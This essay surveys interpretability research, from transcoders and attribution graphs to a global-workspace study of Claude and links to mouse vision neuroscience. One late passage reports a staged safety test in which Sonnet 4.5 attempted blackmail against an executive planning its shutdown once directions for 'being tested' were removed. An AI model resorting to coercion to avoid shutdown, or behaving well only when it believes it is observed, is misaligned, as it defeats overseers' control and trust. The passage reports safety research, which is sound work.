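A sparse autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations without doing the layer's work. Ameisen and colleagues needed features that could stand in for neurons, so they trained a transcoder, which reads the input to a feed-forward layer and predicts that layer's output. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the features aₗ and the predicted output ŷₗ are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

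ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ.

Training sets the tables E and D, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The team calls this transcoder "cross-layer" because a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it may hide steps the model takes.

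The team trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling at the time. The largest Haiku transcoder had 30 million features. Replacing all of a model's neurons with transcoder features loses a lot of information. On text where the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the best replacement chose the same token only about half the time.

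For each prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term at each layer and token position to make up for what the features miss. They also freeze the attention weights, and the numbers that rescale the model's vectors, at their values from a normal run on that prompt. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence for the explanation.

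With attention frozen and features in place of neurons, the input to each feature is a simple sum. An earlier feature s contributes to a later feature t

(activation of s) × (weight from s to t),

where the weight adds up all the direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Take a feature for Texas, with invented numbers. A Dallas feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2, a feature for "state" contributes 0.3, and an error term contributes −0.2. The total is 2.1, and the Texas feature fires if its threshold is lower. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph.

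Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To choose which to keep, the program ignores their signs and calculates each arrow's share of the total input to the feature it points to. The Dallas arrow's share of the input to the Texas feature is 2 / (2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.8. If the Texas feature supplies 0.4 of the input to the answer "Austin", Dallas's influence on the answer through Texas is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If S is the table of all the shares, the series S + S² + S³ + … adds up the influence along routes of every length. Dropping the least influential parts typically removes nine tenths of the graph's nodes but reduces the behaviour it explains by only a fifth. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group related features by hand.

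The finished graph describes the replacement model, which may not work the same way as the original. To test this, researchers change features inside the original model, often by reversing their sign, and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later. The tests of particular graphs were also fairly lenient, because the team usually changed whole groups of features and used the layers where the change had the largest effect.

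### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes, so the cases show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common those mechanisms are.

Error terms account for some of the failures. No arrows lead into an error term, so a researcher who reaches one cannot trace the computation further back. In one test, a user wrote a request for malware in mixed capital and lowercase letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the mixed-case words were error terms, and the team could not find out what triggered the refusal.

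Another problem is that attribution graphs freeze attention, so they don't show why a head attended to a particular token. When a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head supplies "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made "Sally" more likely. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this might count as a step backwards, because the 2021 work on small transformers could explain why the head attended there.

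### Recalling a fact in two steps

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised this answer from a similar sentence, or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both a shortcut and this two-step route.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. In a better test, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, especially when the new place was not a US state, so the second step, finding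 the capital, may be partly specific to states.

Ameisen and colleagues could check the features' labels more strictly in arithmetic, because they could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, one route in Haiku computed the final digit, 5, another estimated the sum as roughly 92, and later features combined these into 95. When the team suppressed the feature for a final 6, the model answered 98, which still had the correct tens digit. The tests also exposed mistakes. The team had relied on examples from ordinary text and misread a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as one for any sum ending in 5. They expected such errors to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as refusal.

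### Choosing a rhyme in advance

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated these features, which later raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to write the second line word by word and select a rhyme only at the end.

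The team then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a feature for "green" taken from another poem. This changed the likely last word when they did it at the line break, but not at other tokens. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

### The comparison with biology

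The title of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) refers to an argument in its introduction. Evolution follows simple principles but has produced intricate organisms, and a simple training procedure has likewise produced intricate mechanisms inside language models. Lindsey and colleagues repeat *Zoom In*'s comparison with microscopes and cells, and liken mapping the connections between features to making a "wiring diagram" of the brain. They warn against taking the cell comparison too literally, because cells are well defined and features are not.

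As in *Zoom In*, the comparison with biology is also a way to defend descriptive case studies. The technique takes little from biology beyond the sparse coding behind its features. Its frozen attention and sums over paths come from the 2021 transformer work. Ameisen and colleagues trace the word "feature" partly to the "feature detectors" of neuroscience.

### Global workspace theory

A year later, neuroscience had a much more direct influence. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model has the properties described by a theory of the brain.

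Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In this theory, the brain is a collection of specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. A driver who notices a red light can mention it, remember it or brake, because the processors for speech, memory and movement all receive the same information. The workspace can hold only a little information at a time, so contents compete to enter it.

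The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version, in which cells with long connections carry the broadcast. It predicts that when a person becomes aware of a stimulus, activity should jump to a strong, widespread state after about a quarter of a second, which is called "ignition". The response to an unnoticed stimulus should quickly die away.

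The theory deals with access consciousness, meaning that information is available for speech, reasoning and controlling action. Philosophers disagree about how this relates to subjective experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position. They looked for representations that a model can report, call up on instruction, reason with and use in many tasks, but does not need for routine processing.

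### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

People can usually put conscious thoughts into words, so the team searched for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes its name from the mathematical term for a table of rates of change. In this case, the table records how much each number in the final residual stream would change if a number in an earlier layer rose slightly. For each layer l, the team computed

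Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t),

where h is the residual stream, t is a token position and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by Jₗ, rescale the result and apply the model's own unembedding matrix, which gives a ranked list of tokens.

The average separates a concept from the use a model makes of it in one context. In a question about legs, an activation for "spider" may mainly raise the score of "eight". With invented numbers, its effects in three prompts might be:

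| Subject of the prompt | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Homes | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Fears | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 |

"Spider" doesn't have the largest effect in either of the first two prompts, but it has the largest average effect. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to an earlier layer. This works well near the end of a model but less well in earlier layers, where the model represents things differently.

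The Jacobian lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of all these directions could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added with positive weights. This is a form of sparse coding in which the dictionary comes from the model's vocabulary instead of being learned from its activations.

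The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the lens gives mostly unreadable results for the first third of the layers. After that it shows concepts related to the task, and in the last few layers it shows little more than the next token.

### Swapping one concept for another

The lens is built to find directions that affect what the model says, so it isn't surprising that changing one can change the model's answer. When the team asked Sonnet to think of a sport and name it, replacing the "soccer" direction with "rugby" made it answer "rugby". Tests with words the model never says are more informative. When the team asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

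A similar swap worked on a planned rhyme. After a line ending in "night", the lens showed "fight" before the model began the next line. Replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word also influenced the word before it.

To test whether any direction that represents a spider would work equally well, the team derived representations of concepts without using the lens, split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped the parts separately.

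| What the team swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the first column, a swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the second, the matching answer had to be the most likely. The J-space part made up only about 6 to 15% of a representation's variance but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by putting the concept back into the J-space. This is the paper's best evidence that the lens has found something special about the model, not just a convenient way to read it.

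The model also had some control over these contents. When the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. A concept appeared most often when the model was told to think about it, less often when it was told to ignore it, and least often when the concept wasn't mentioned. People have similar difficulty when they try not to think of a white bear.

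The evidence for broadcasting is more mixed. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the team doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

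The weights are further evidence, since the feed-forward parts of the middle layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports that, in some parts of the network, J-space directions have about a hundred times as many components reading from and writing to them as ordinary directions do.

### Removing the J-space

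To test routine processing, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then identified the passage as French, and when prompted for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when prompted to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The team then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge sentiment and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working, probably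 because the text then held the intermediate results.

This pattern fits the theory, though partly by definition. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model's automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need the J-space, but they cannot yet predict which new tasks will need it. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and few people would call answering them automatic.

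### What Dehaene and Naccache accept and dispute

Anthropic invited two of the theory's developers to respond. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. The finding also supports their own theory, so their objections are more informative than their praise. They accept that the J-space, like the brain's workspace, is reportable, selective, limited and broadly connected, that its contents can be used flexibly, and that deliberate processing is separate from automatic processing. They add that its limits may resemble those of human introspection. Earlier work had shown that a model's account of how it adds numbers has little to do with how it actually adds them.

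In their first draft, they objected that the team had not demonstrated ignition. In a later experiment, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors for two country names in varying proportions. The activations followed the mixture smoothly in early layers, but starting about 38% of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items in human working memory. Further tests with lists of unrelated words found only about six present at a time, and one or two in any single layer. The two neuroscientists agree that these results suggest limited capacity, but are unsure whether the limits resemble human ones.

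Loops between brain areas sustain the human workspace, whereas a transformer passes information forwards through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache grant that the model's many layers, and its rereading of its own output, may partly make up for the lack of loops. They also expect the brain to have specialised workspace cells, whereas J-space directions share their neurons with everything else. They consider this difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious. They give more weight to the model's lack of a body and of lasting memories of conversations, and think that Claude probably has no sense of a continuous self.

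Neuroscientists also proposed experiments, again influencing what the interpretability researchers tested. Following one of their suggestions, the team gave the model a passage that implied France without naming it, then asked it to name a different country. Removing the "France" direction from the early workspace layers made the model about five times as likely to name France anyway, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to.

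Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, give a more reserved response in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They find strong evidence that some representations are privileged, but not yet that these form a single, unified system. The lens selects directions that affect later output, so the finding that they have wide influence may partly reflect how the team chose them. Butlin and colleagues also note that the theory requires separate modules for the workspace to connect, which Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found. In the same collection, Neel Nanda reports replicating some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights.

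### From circuits to higher-level descriptions

The Jacobian lens shows which words an activation favours, but not which features and weights produced that activation. Gurnee and colleagues have not found the mechanism that brings a concept into the J-space. Their closest finding to a circuit is a small group of attention heads that copy J-space contents between token positions. Removing these heads cut the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not reduce it.

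Two other methods that Gurnee and colleagues discuss also describe activations at a higher level. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for emotions that are the same whether the emotion belongs to the user, a fictional character or the AI assistant. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description and tries to reconstruct the activation from it. The description can express relationships that a list of single tokens cannot, but the method takes more computation and the description may include things that are not in the activation.

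Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *Circuit-Tracer*, a software library for finding circuits of features, so researchers outside Anthropic can use the approach too.

Higher-level descriptions can be useful for safety even without a circuit. In one staged test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 trials, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model processed the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed directions related to being tested, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. Its internal representation of the situation as a test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour, although it still refused in most cases on ethical grounds.

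## Looking for the same features in brains, 2019 to 2026

Anthropic's researchers used a theory of the brain to decide what to look for in a language model. For a long time, the known resemblances between brains and networks were not cases of influence in the other direction, where neuroscientists learn from a network what to look for in a brain. As *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges, neuroscientists had found curve detectors in animals before anyone found them in InceptionV1, and a feature already known from brains is easy to recognise in a network.

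A feature that turned up first in a network and only later in an animal would be more convincing. Olah and colleagues proposed this test in 2020, with high-low frequency detectors as a candidate, and wrote that a success would be extremely strong evidence for universality. By then, neuroscientists had begun using artificial networks to find out what living cells respond to.

### Images made for living cells

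Activation maximisation depends on a gradient, which researchers cannot compute for a living cell. They also cannot try every picture, because there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible pictures of 100 by 100 pixels even if every pixel is black or white (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019, *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*).

They used the cell's responses to guide the search. A generator network, trained on more than a million photographs, turned a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The team started with 40 grey textures, showed each one to a monkey for a tenth of a second and recorded the response of a cell, or a small group of cells, in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. They kept the ten lists that produced the strongest responses, then mixed and randomly altered them to make 30 new lists. They repeated this for up to 250 rounds.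 The method is called XDREAM, after DeepDream, but unlike DeepDream it doesn't need a gradient.

In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, the response to the synthetic images changed significantly over the rounds, with an average rise of 25 to 84 impulses per second depending on the monkey. The strongest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the strongest response to a natural one in 25 experiments, and was higher in 24 of them.

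The images generated for one cell developed into a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown one with dark spots. Two days later, the team showed the same cell 2,550 natural pictures, and five of the ten that excited it most showed a monkey's head and torso. Some details of the brown shape may have come from the generator rather than the cell, but the natural pictures suggest that the search had found roughly what the cell responds to.

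Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an object-recognition network to design images for particular brain cells, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* (2019). They first matched the network's artificial neurons to cells in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, by comparing how both responded to the same images. On average, the cells were about 40% more active for the designed images than for natural ones. The team could also excite most of the cells they tested without exciting the neighbouring cells much.

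The network predicted responses to natural images with nearly 90% accuracy, but to the synthetic images with only about 54%, so a model that predicts a cell's responses well on photographs can be much less reliable on unfamiliar pictures. DiCarlo argued that such models were already useful whether or not anyone understood how they worked. This is a fair claim about controlling cells, but it doesn't establish whether the network and the brain contain the same features.

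### The inception loop

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, trained a network on the recorded cells themselves. Their procedure, named after the film *Inception*, has four steps:

1. Show an awake mouse thousands of photographs and record how cells in its primary visual cortex respond.
2. Train a convolutional network overnight to predict each cell's response to any image.
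3. Use activation maximisation on this network to make the image that should excite a chosen cell most.
4. Show the images to the same mouse on a later day and record from the same cells.

The network stands in for the cells, so the researchers can run millions of tests on it that would take far too long in an animal. The last step checks whether the network's predictions were correct.

The team recorded more than 2,000 cells in each of five mice and made images for 150 cells per mouse. Many of the images contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, although textbooks describe cells in this area as detectors of edges or stripes at a certain angle. When the team tested the images on one of the mice, 131 of the 150 cells responded more strongly to them than to the best striped patch it could find.

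The result shows that many cells prefer something more complicated than stripes. But it probably exaggerates how common such cells are, because the team had chosen cells whose responses the convolutional network predicted much better than a simple linear model did.

Walker and colleagues write that methods for visualizing the hidden features of artificial networks inspired their image synthesis. They cite 2009 work by Erhan and colleagues and the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*.

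### A receptive field in two parts

All ten researchers behind the inception loop later worked on a larger study of how much the image that most excites a neuron can change without weakening its response. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed each mouse 5,100 photographs and trained networks to predict the neurons' responses. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median normalised correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71.

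"Normalised" means that the score allows for noise. A cell's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model would make errors. If the best possible correlation for a cell were 0.8 and the network achieved 0.57, its score would be 0.57 / 0.8 = 0.71.

For each chosen cell, the program made 20 images that differed as much as possible but should all excite the cell strongly. It minimised

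L = (1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r_best, 0) − λd,

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, r_best is the predicted response to the cell's best image, d is the distance between the two most similar images in the set, and λ sets how much variety counts. An image predicted to reach 80% of the best response adds 0.05 to the sum, while one predicted to reach 90% adds nothing. Once every image reaches 85%, the program can lower L only by making the images more varied. *Feature Visualization* had used a diversity term for the same purpose.

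Ding and colleagues first tried the method on simulated versions of Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Simulated simple cells gave 20 nearly identical striped patches. Simulated complex cells gave patches with stripes at the same angle but in shifted positions. Some real cells gave similar results, but many gave a new pattern, in which one part of the image stayed the same and the other varied. The varied part looked like pieces cut from different places in a single texture. The researchers call this pattern bipartite invariance.

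The team then tested the varied images in eight mice. On average, 500 neurons responded to their varied images at 75% of the level for their best image. This was significantly below the predicted 85%, but the images still drove the neurons strongly. As a control, the team altered each neuron's best image in random directions. These images were closer to the best image than the varied ones were, yet they produced only 55% of the varied images' response. The neurons therefore tolerate particular kinds of change rather than any small change.

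To test the two-part description, the researchers built new images directly from it:

image = (a piece of the texture in the variable part) + (the best image in the fixed part).

These images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while images that used a texture across the whole receptive field produced only 31%. In the living cells, blanking out the fixed part of the best image reduced the response to 74%, and blanking out the variable part reduced it to 33%.

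The team chose most of the retested cells from the half with the more varied images because it wanted to study that variety. But tests on cells chosen at random from the reliable and well-predicted ones gave similar results.

### Fine detail on one side

The connection with high-low frequency detectors came from comparing the two parts. In a sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, 76.5% preferred higher frequencies (finer detail) in the variable part than in the fixed part, and only about 5% significantly preferred the opposite. The simulated simple and complex cells showed almost no such difference.

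Ding and colleagues suspected that the cells help to separate objects from their backgrounds. They cut more than a million pieces out of bird photographs in which people had marked each bird's outline. They then used the network to predict which pieces would excite each cell most. In these pieces, the edge of the bird tended to line up with the boundary between the two parts of the cell's receptive field.

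They then replaced the birds and backgrounds with plain stripes that differed in width, angle or both. A quarter of the pictures had the same stripes throughout, and so had no boundary. The preferred picture contained a boundary for 99.1% of the mouse neurons, compared with 16.7% of the simulated simple cells and 25% of the simulated complex cells. Because three quarters of the pictures had a boundary, chance alone might have produced a figure of about 75%. The contrast with the simulated cells is therefore more informative than the 99.1% figure alone.

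The variable part tended to line up with the finer stripes, whether those stripes filled the bird or the background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* likewise reports that the neurons it describes fire at a change in frequency even when there is no object boundary. Ding and colleagues draw this parallel and suggest that artificial and biological visual systems may share this feature.

### How close the match is

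The resemblance is real but partial:

| | InceptionV1's detectors | Mouse neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Side with fine detail | Responds to fine textures in general | Responds to any piece of one preferred texture |
| Smoother side | Responds to smooth areas in general | Requires a particular coarse pattern |
| How common they are | 15 neurons in one layer | Most sampled neurons have the frequency preference |
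| Known inputs | One group of earlier neurons for each frequency | Not yet traced |

The frequency preference is also fairly weak in natural images. When the researchers put pieces of photographs into one part of the receptive field, the correlation between frequency and predicted response was typically 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part.

The researchers based all the boundary tests on the network's predictions and did not show the birds or the striped pictures to the mice. Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, says in the University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026) that the predicted best images "are not fantasies of our AI model". The recordings support this for the two-part images, but not yet for the preference for boundaries. Striped birds are unlike the photographs used to train the network, and the MIT experiment showed how far a model's accuracy can fall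 on unfamiliar pictures. Showing the striped pictures to mice would be a straightforward next step.

The team also found the feature with a convolutional network, the kind of network that contains high-low frequency detectors, so the images might reflect the network's own features rather than the cells'. Several results count against this. The same method gave the textbook answers for simulated cells, and the living cells responded to the images. Other network designs and another way of making the images gave similar results. But the search could only find features that the network could represent, so it may have missed other properties of the mouse cells.

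InceptionV1 and the models of the mouse cells also both learned from ImageNet photographs, whose backgrounds are often out of focus. The mice did not learn to see from these photographs, so the shared training data cannot explain why their cells have this preference. But the data could have affected which of the cells' preferences the models captured best.

The study does not show that people or monkeys have such cells either. Ding and colleagues note important differences in how the primary visual cortex is organised in mice and primates. They point to one suggestive similarity in people, who often see the area with finer detail as the object and the smoother area as the background.

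Ding and colleagues were looking for any changes a cell would tolerate, not testing the suggestion from 2020. They discuss high-low frequency detectors only after reporting what they found, which makes it less likely that they saw the feature because they expected it. But the two groups had some connection. *Zoom In* thanks Sophia Sanborn for her deep engagement with possible links to neuroscience, and she is one of the 31 authors of the 2026 paper. The idea that these detectors might exist in brains had also come from neuroscientists, who may have had other reasons to expect it.

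This is the best example so far of researchers describing a feature in an artificial network before anyone reported something similar in an animal. It falls short of the "extremely strong evidence" that Olah and colleagues had hoped for, because the match is loose and no one has done the most relevant tests on living cells.

### From features to wiring

The universality claim also covers circuits. To support that part, researchers would need to show that the mouse's two-part cells receive inputs like those of InceptionV1's detectors.

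Ding and colleagues used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from more than 75,000 neurons with a map of the connections between many of them. They examined 19 neurons and the 570 that received signals from them. They compared these connected pairs with pairs of neurons whose fibres passed close to each other without connecting.

On average, the receiving neuron tolerated more variation than the sending neuron, by 0.16 on the team's index for connected pairs and 0.14 for comparison pairs. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 proposal that complex cells combine signals from simpler ones, for which direct evidence had been hard to get. But the effect is small and based on only 19 sending neurons. The team did not show that a two-part cell receives fine detail from one group of neurons and smooth patterns from another. They expect that to become possible as researchers complete more of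 the map.

### Memory and mixed responses

The comparison between induction heads and human memory concerns behaviour more than wiring. When people study the list "boat, lamp, apple, chair" and then recall the words in any order, they tend to follow "lamp" with a neighbouring word, and "apple" is more likely than "boat". Psychologists explain this with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, in which the mind stores each word together with a slowly changing mental context. Recalling a word brings back its context, which cues words studied at about the same time, especially the ones that followed.

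An induction head does something similar when it finds an earlier copy of the current token and moves on to the token after it. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) argue that induction heads and the memory model are alike in behaviour, function and mechanism. They found heads that resemble the memory model mainly in the middle and later layers of language models, and these heads had biases qualitatively like those of people. The results of removing them suggest that they contribute to in-context learning.

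This lets researchers describe the heads with a model that psychologists already use. But psychologists designed that model to explain how people recall lists, and matching it does not show that the brain contains anything like an attention head. The memory model also came first, so the comparison explains a resemblance but does not predict anything new about the brain.

Brains also resemble artificial networks in having polysemantic neurons. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026) reports that most neurons in visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no connection in meaning. One neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

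These neurons may detect a smaller feature that all the images share, which people overlook because they see whole objects. For example, a centipede, a truck and a bridge might all contain a row of repeated parts. If so, the neurons are not polysemantic in the same sense as InceptionV1's neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered this kind of explanation for the InceptionV1 neuron and rejected it, because one synthetic image showed eyes and whiskers and another showed shiny car fronts. Similar synthetic images could help to show whether a biological neuron detects one shared feature or several unrelated ones.

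### Whether artificial networks share features

The evidence is stronger for artificial networks, where researchers can inspect the weights. Researchers widely accept that the first layer of a vision network trained on photographs learns striped edge detectors. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV4 were individual neurons, so the team did not have to search for a combination of neurons that happened to fit.

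Earlier studies had compared networks by looking for neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues thought this evidence was suggestive but not enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would often be active on the same photographs. They wanted researchers to establish what each feature responds to and then check that different networks build it from similar parts. High-low frequency detectors come closest to this standard, because several networks build them in the same way.

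If such matches were common, researchers could compile what Olah and colleagues called a "periodic table of visual features", but the evidence does not show that they are. Even for high-low frequency detectors, researchers found only three candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, each for a different orientation. The authors expected networks trained on most practical collections of photographs to develop these detectors, but they could imagine an artificial collection that would not produce them. Training networks on pictures without blurred backgrounds would test how much the feature depends on the training photographs.

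Induction heads appear to be common in language models, but those in GPT-2 seem to rely on a different circuit from those in Anthropic's small models. Whether they count as universal therefore depends on whether universality refers to behaviour or to circuits.

Features in larger language models are harder to compare because researchers usually find them with sparse autoencoders, whose features depend on the size of the dictionary. If the dictionaries from two models differ, the models themselves may differ, or the method may have split the same features in different ways. Matching features can also mislead, because they may partly reflect patterns in text that both models were trained on.

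## How much of this came from neuroscience and biology

Lee Sharkey claims that mechanistic interpretability inherited almost everything from computational neuroscience and connectionism. Sharkey offers a list of resemblances and an argument about what happened when interpretability researchers overlooked the older fields. The resemblances alone are not enough to support the claim, because research fields can arrive at similar ideas independently, just as brains and artificial networks can develop similar features.

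### Sharkey's argument

The list in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* covers concepts, methods and standards. The concepts are that networks represent things, that one representation can spread over many neurons, that several representations can add up in the same neurons, and that networks build abstract representations out of simpler ones. The methods include looking for the inputs that most excite a neuron, switching off parts of a network (neuroscientists burn or cool parts of brains to do this), and dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many neurons in a few numbers. As for standards, researchers in both fields consider it a real contribution to show that a single neuron seems to represent something interesting, such as Jennifer Aniston (a brain cell) or Donald Trump (a neuron in CLIP).

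Sharkey thinks *Zoom In* reapplied basic ideas of the older tradition when it called features the units of a network and said that weights connect them into circuits. Neuroscientists also already knew that many cells respond to mixtures of things, but the field did not adopt this idea. As a result, polysemantic neurons became its first crisis and held up circuits researchers for several years. Sparse dictionaries, the solution they eventually adopted, were also familiar in neuroscience.

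When a commenter asked about the practical implications, Sharkey estimated that knowing the older neuroscience work better would not have saved interpretability researchers a huge amount of time. Sharkey added that interpretability has largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of relevant ideas.

Sharkey also calls the classification subjective. Someone who came to interpretability from machine learning could just as reasonably see it as a part of machine learning that had to fight for acceptance there. If the classification depends on how a person came to interpretability, it can't show which ideas researchers took from each field.

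### What the critics say

The reader with a neuroscience background who objected to Sharkey's parallels pointed out that neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped when these ideas arose, roughly from the 1960s to the 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, worked for a time in a psychology department. The reader conceded that neuroscience has some claim to the ideas, because neuroscientists kept working on them while computer science departments mostly set them aside. But the reader doubted that many theoretical advances in computational neuroscience between 1990 and 2020 had contributed to interpretability.

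Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field published in 1996, is the clearest example of an idea that circuits researchers took from neuroscience. Research on mixed selectivity dates from the same period, but according to Sharkey, they did not draw on it and found polysemantic neurons independently.

A better test is to ask what interpretability researchers would have done if computational neuroscience had never existed. The reader thought researchers would undoubtedly have tried switching neurons off, but was less sure about some narrower practices, such as using dimensionality reduction to look for cycles in a network's activations. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange between the two fields, observes that machine learning researchers often reinvent neuroscience's tools when they don't borrow them. If so, many of the similarities on Sharkey's list could have arisen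 independently.

Sharkey suggests that the field may have neglected a 2013 study by David Sussillo and Omri Barak because it was close to neuroscience. A simpler explanation is that their method only works on recurrent networks, which feed their own output back into themselves, and probably could not have worked on convolutional networks such as InceptionV1. Another commenter pointed this out, and Sharkey accepted it.

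Others complained that the history leaves out the large machine learning literature on explaining models. The reader with the neuroscience background agreed that computational neuroscience is the best candidate if one must name a parent field other than machine learning, but called that a low bar.

### What is easier in an artificial network

Chris Olah had compared the two fields four years earlier in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). It opens with the disclaimer "I don't know anything much about actual neuroscience" and lists reasons why Olah's job is easier than a neuroscientist's. Olah argued that interpretability researchers should exploit these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible", because neuroscientists had only begun to understand the brain after decades of work. The list therefore shows where interpretability methods could differ from those of neuroscience.

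The most basic advantage of studying artificial networks is that they are easier to record from. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of cells, has limited control over which ones, and can show the animal only so many stimuli. A researcher with an artificial network can record every neuron's response to millions of images. The recordings contain no noise, the neurons' responses don't weaken with repeated use, and the researcher can return to exactly the same neurons to measure something they missed.

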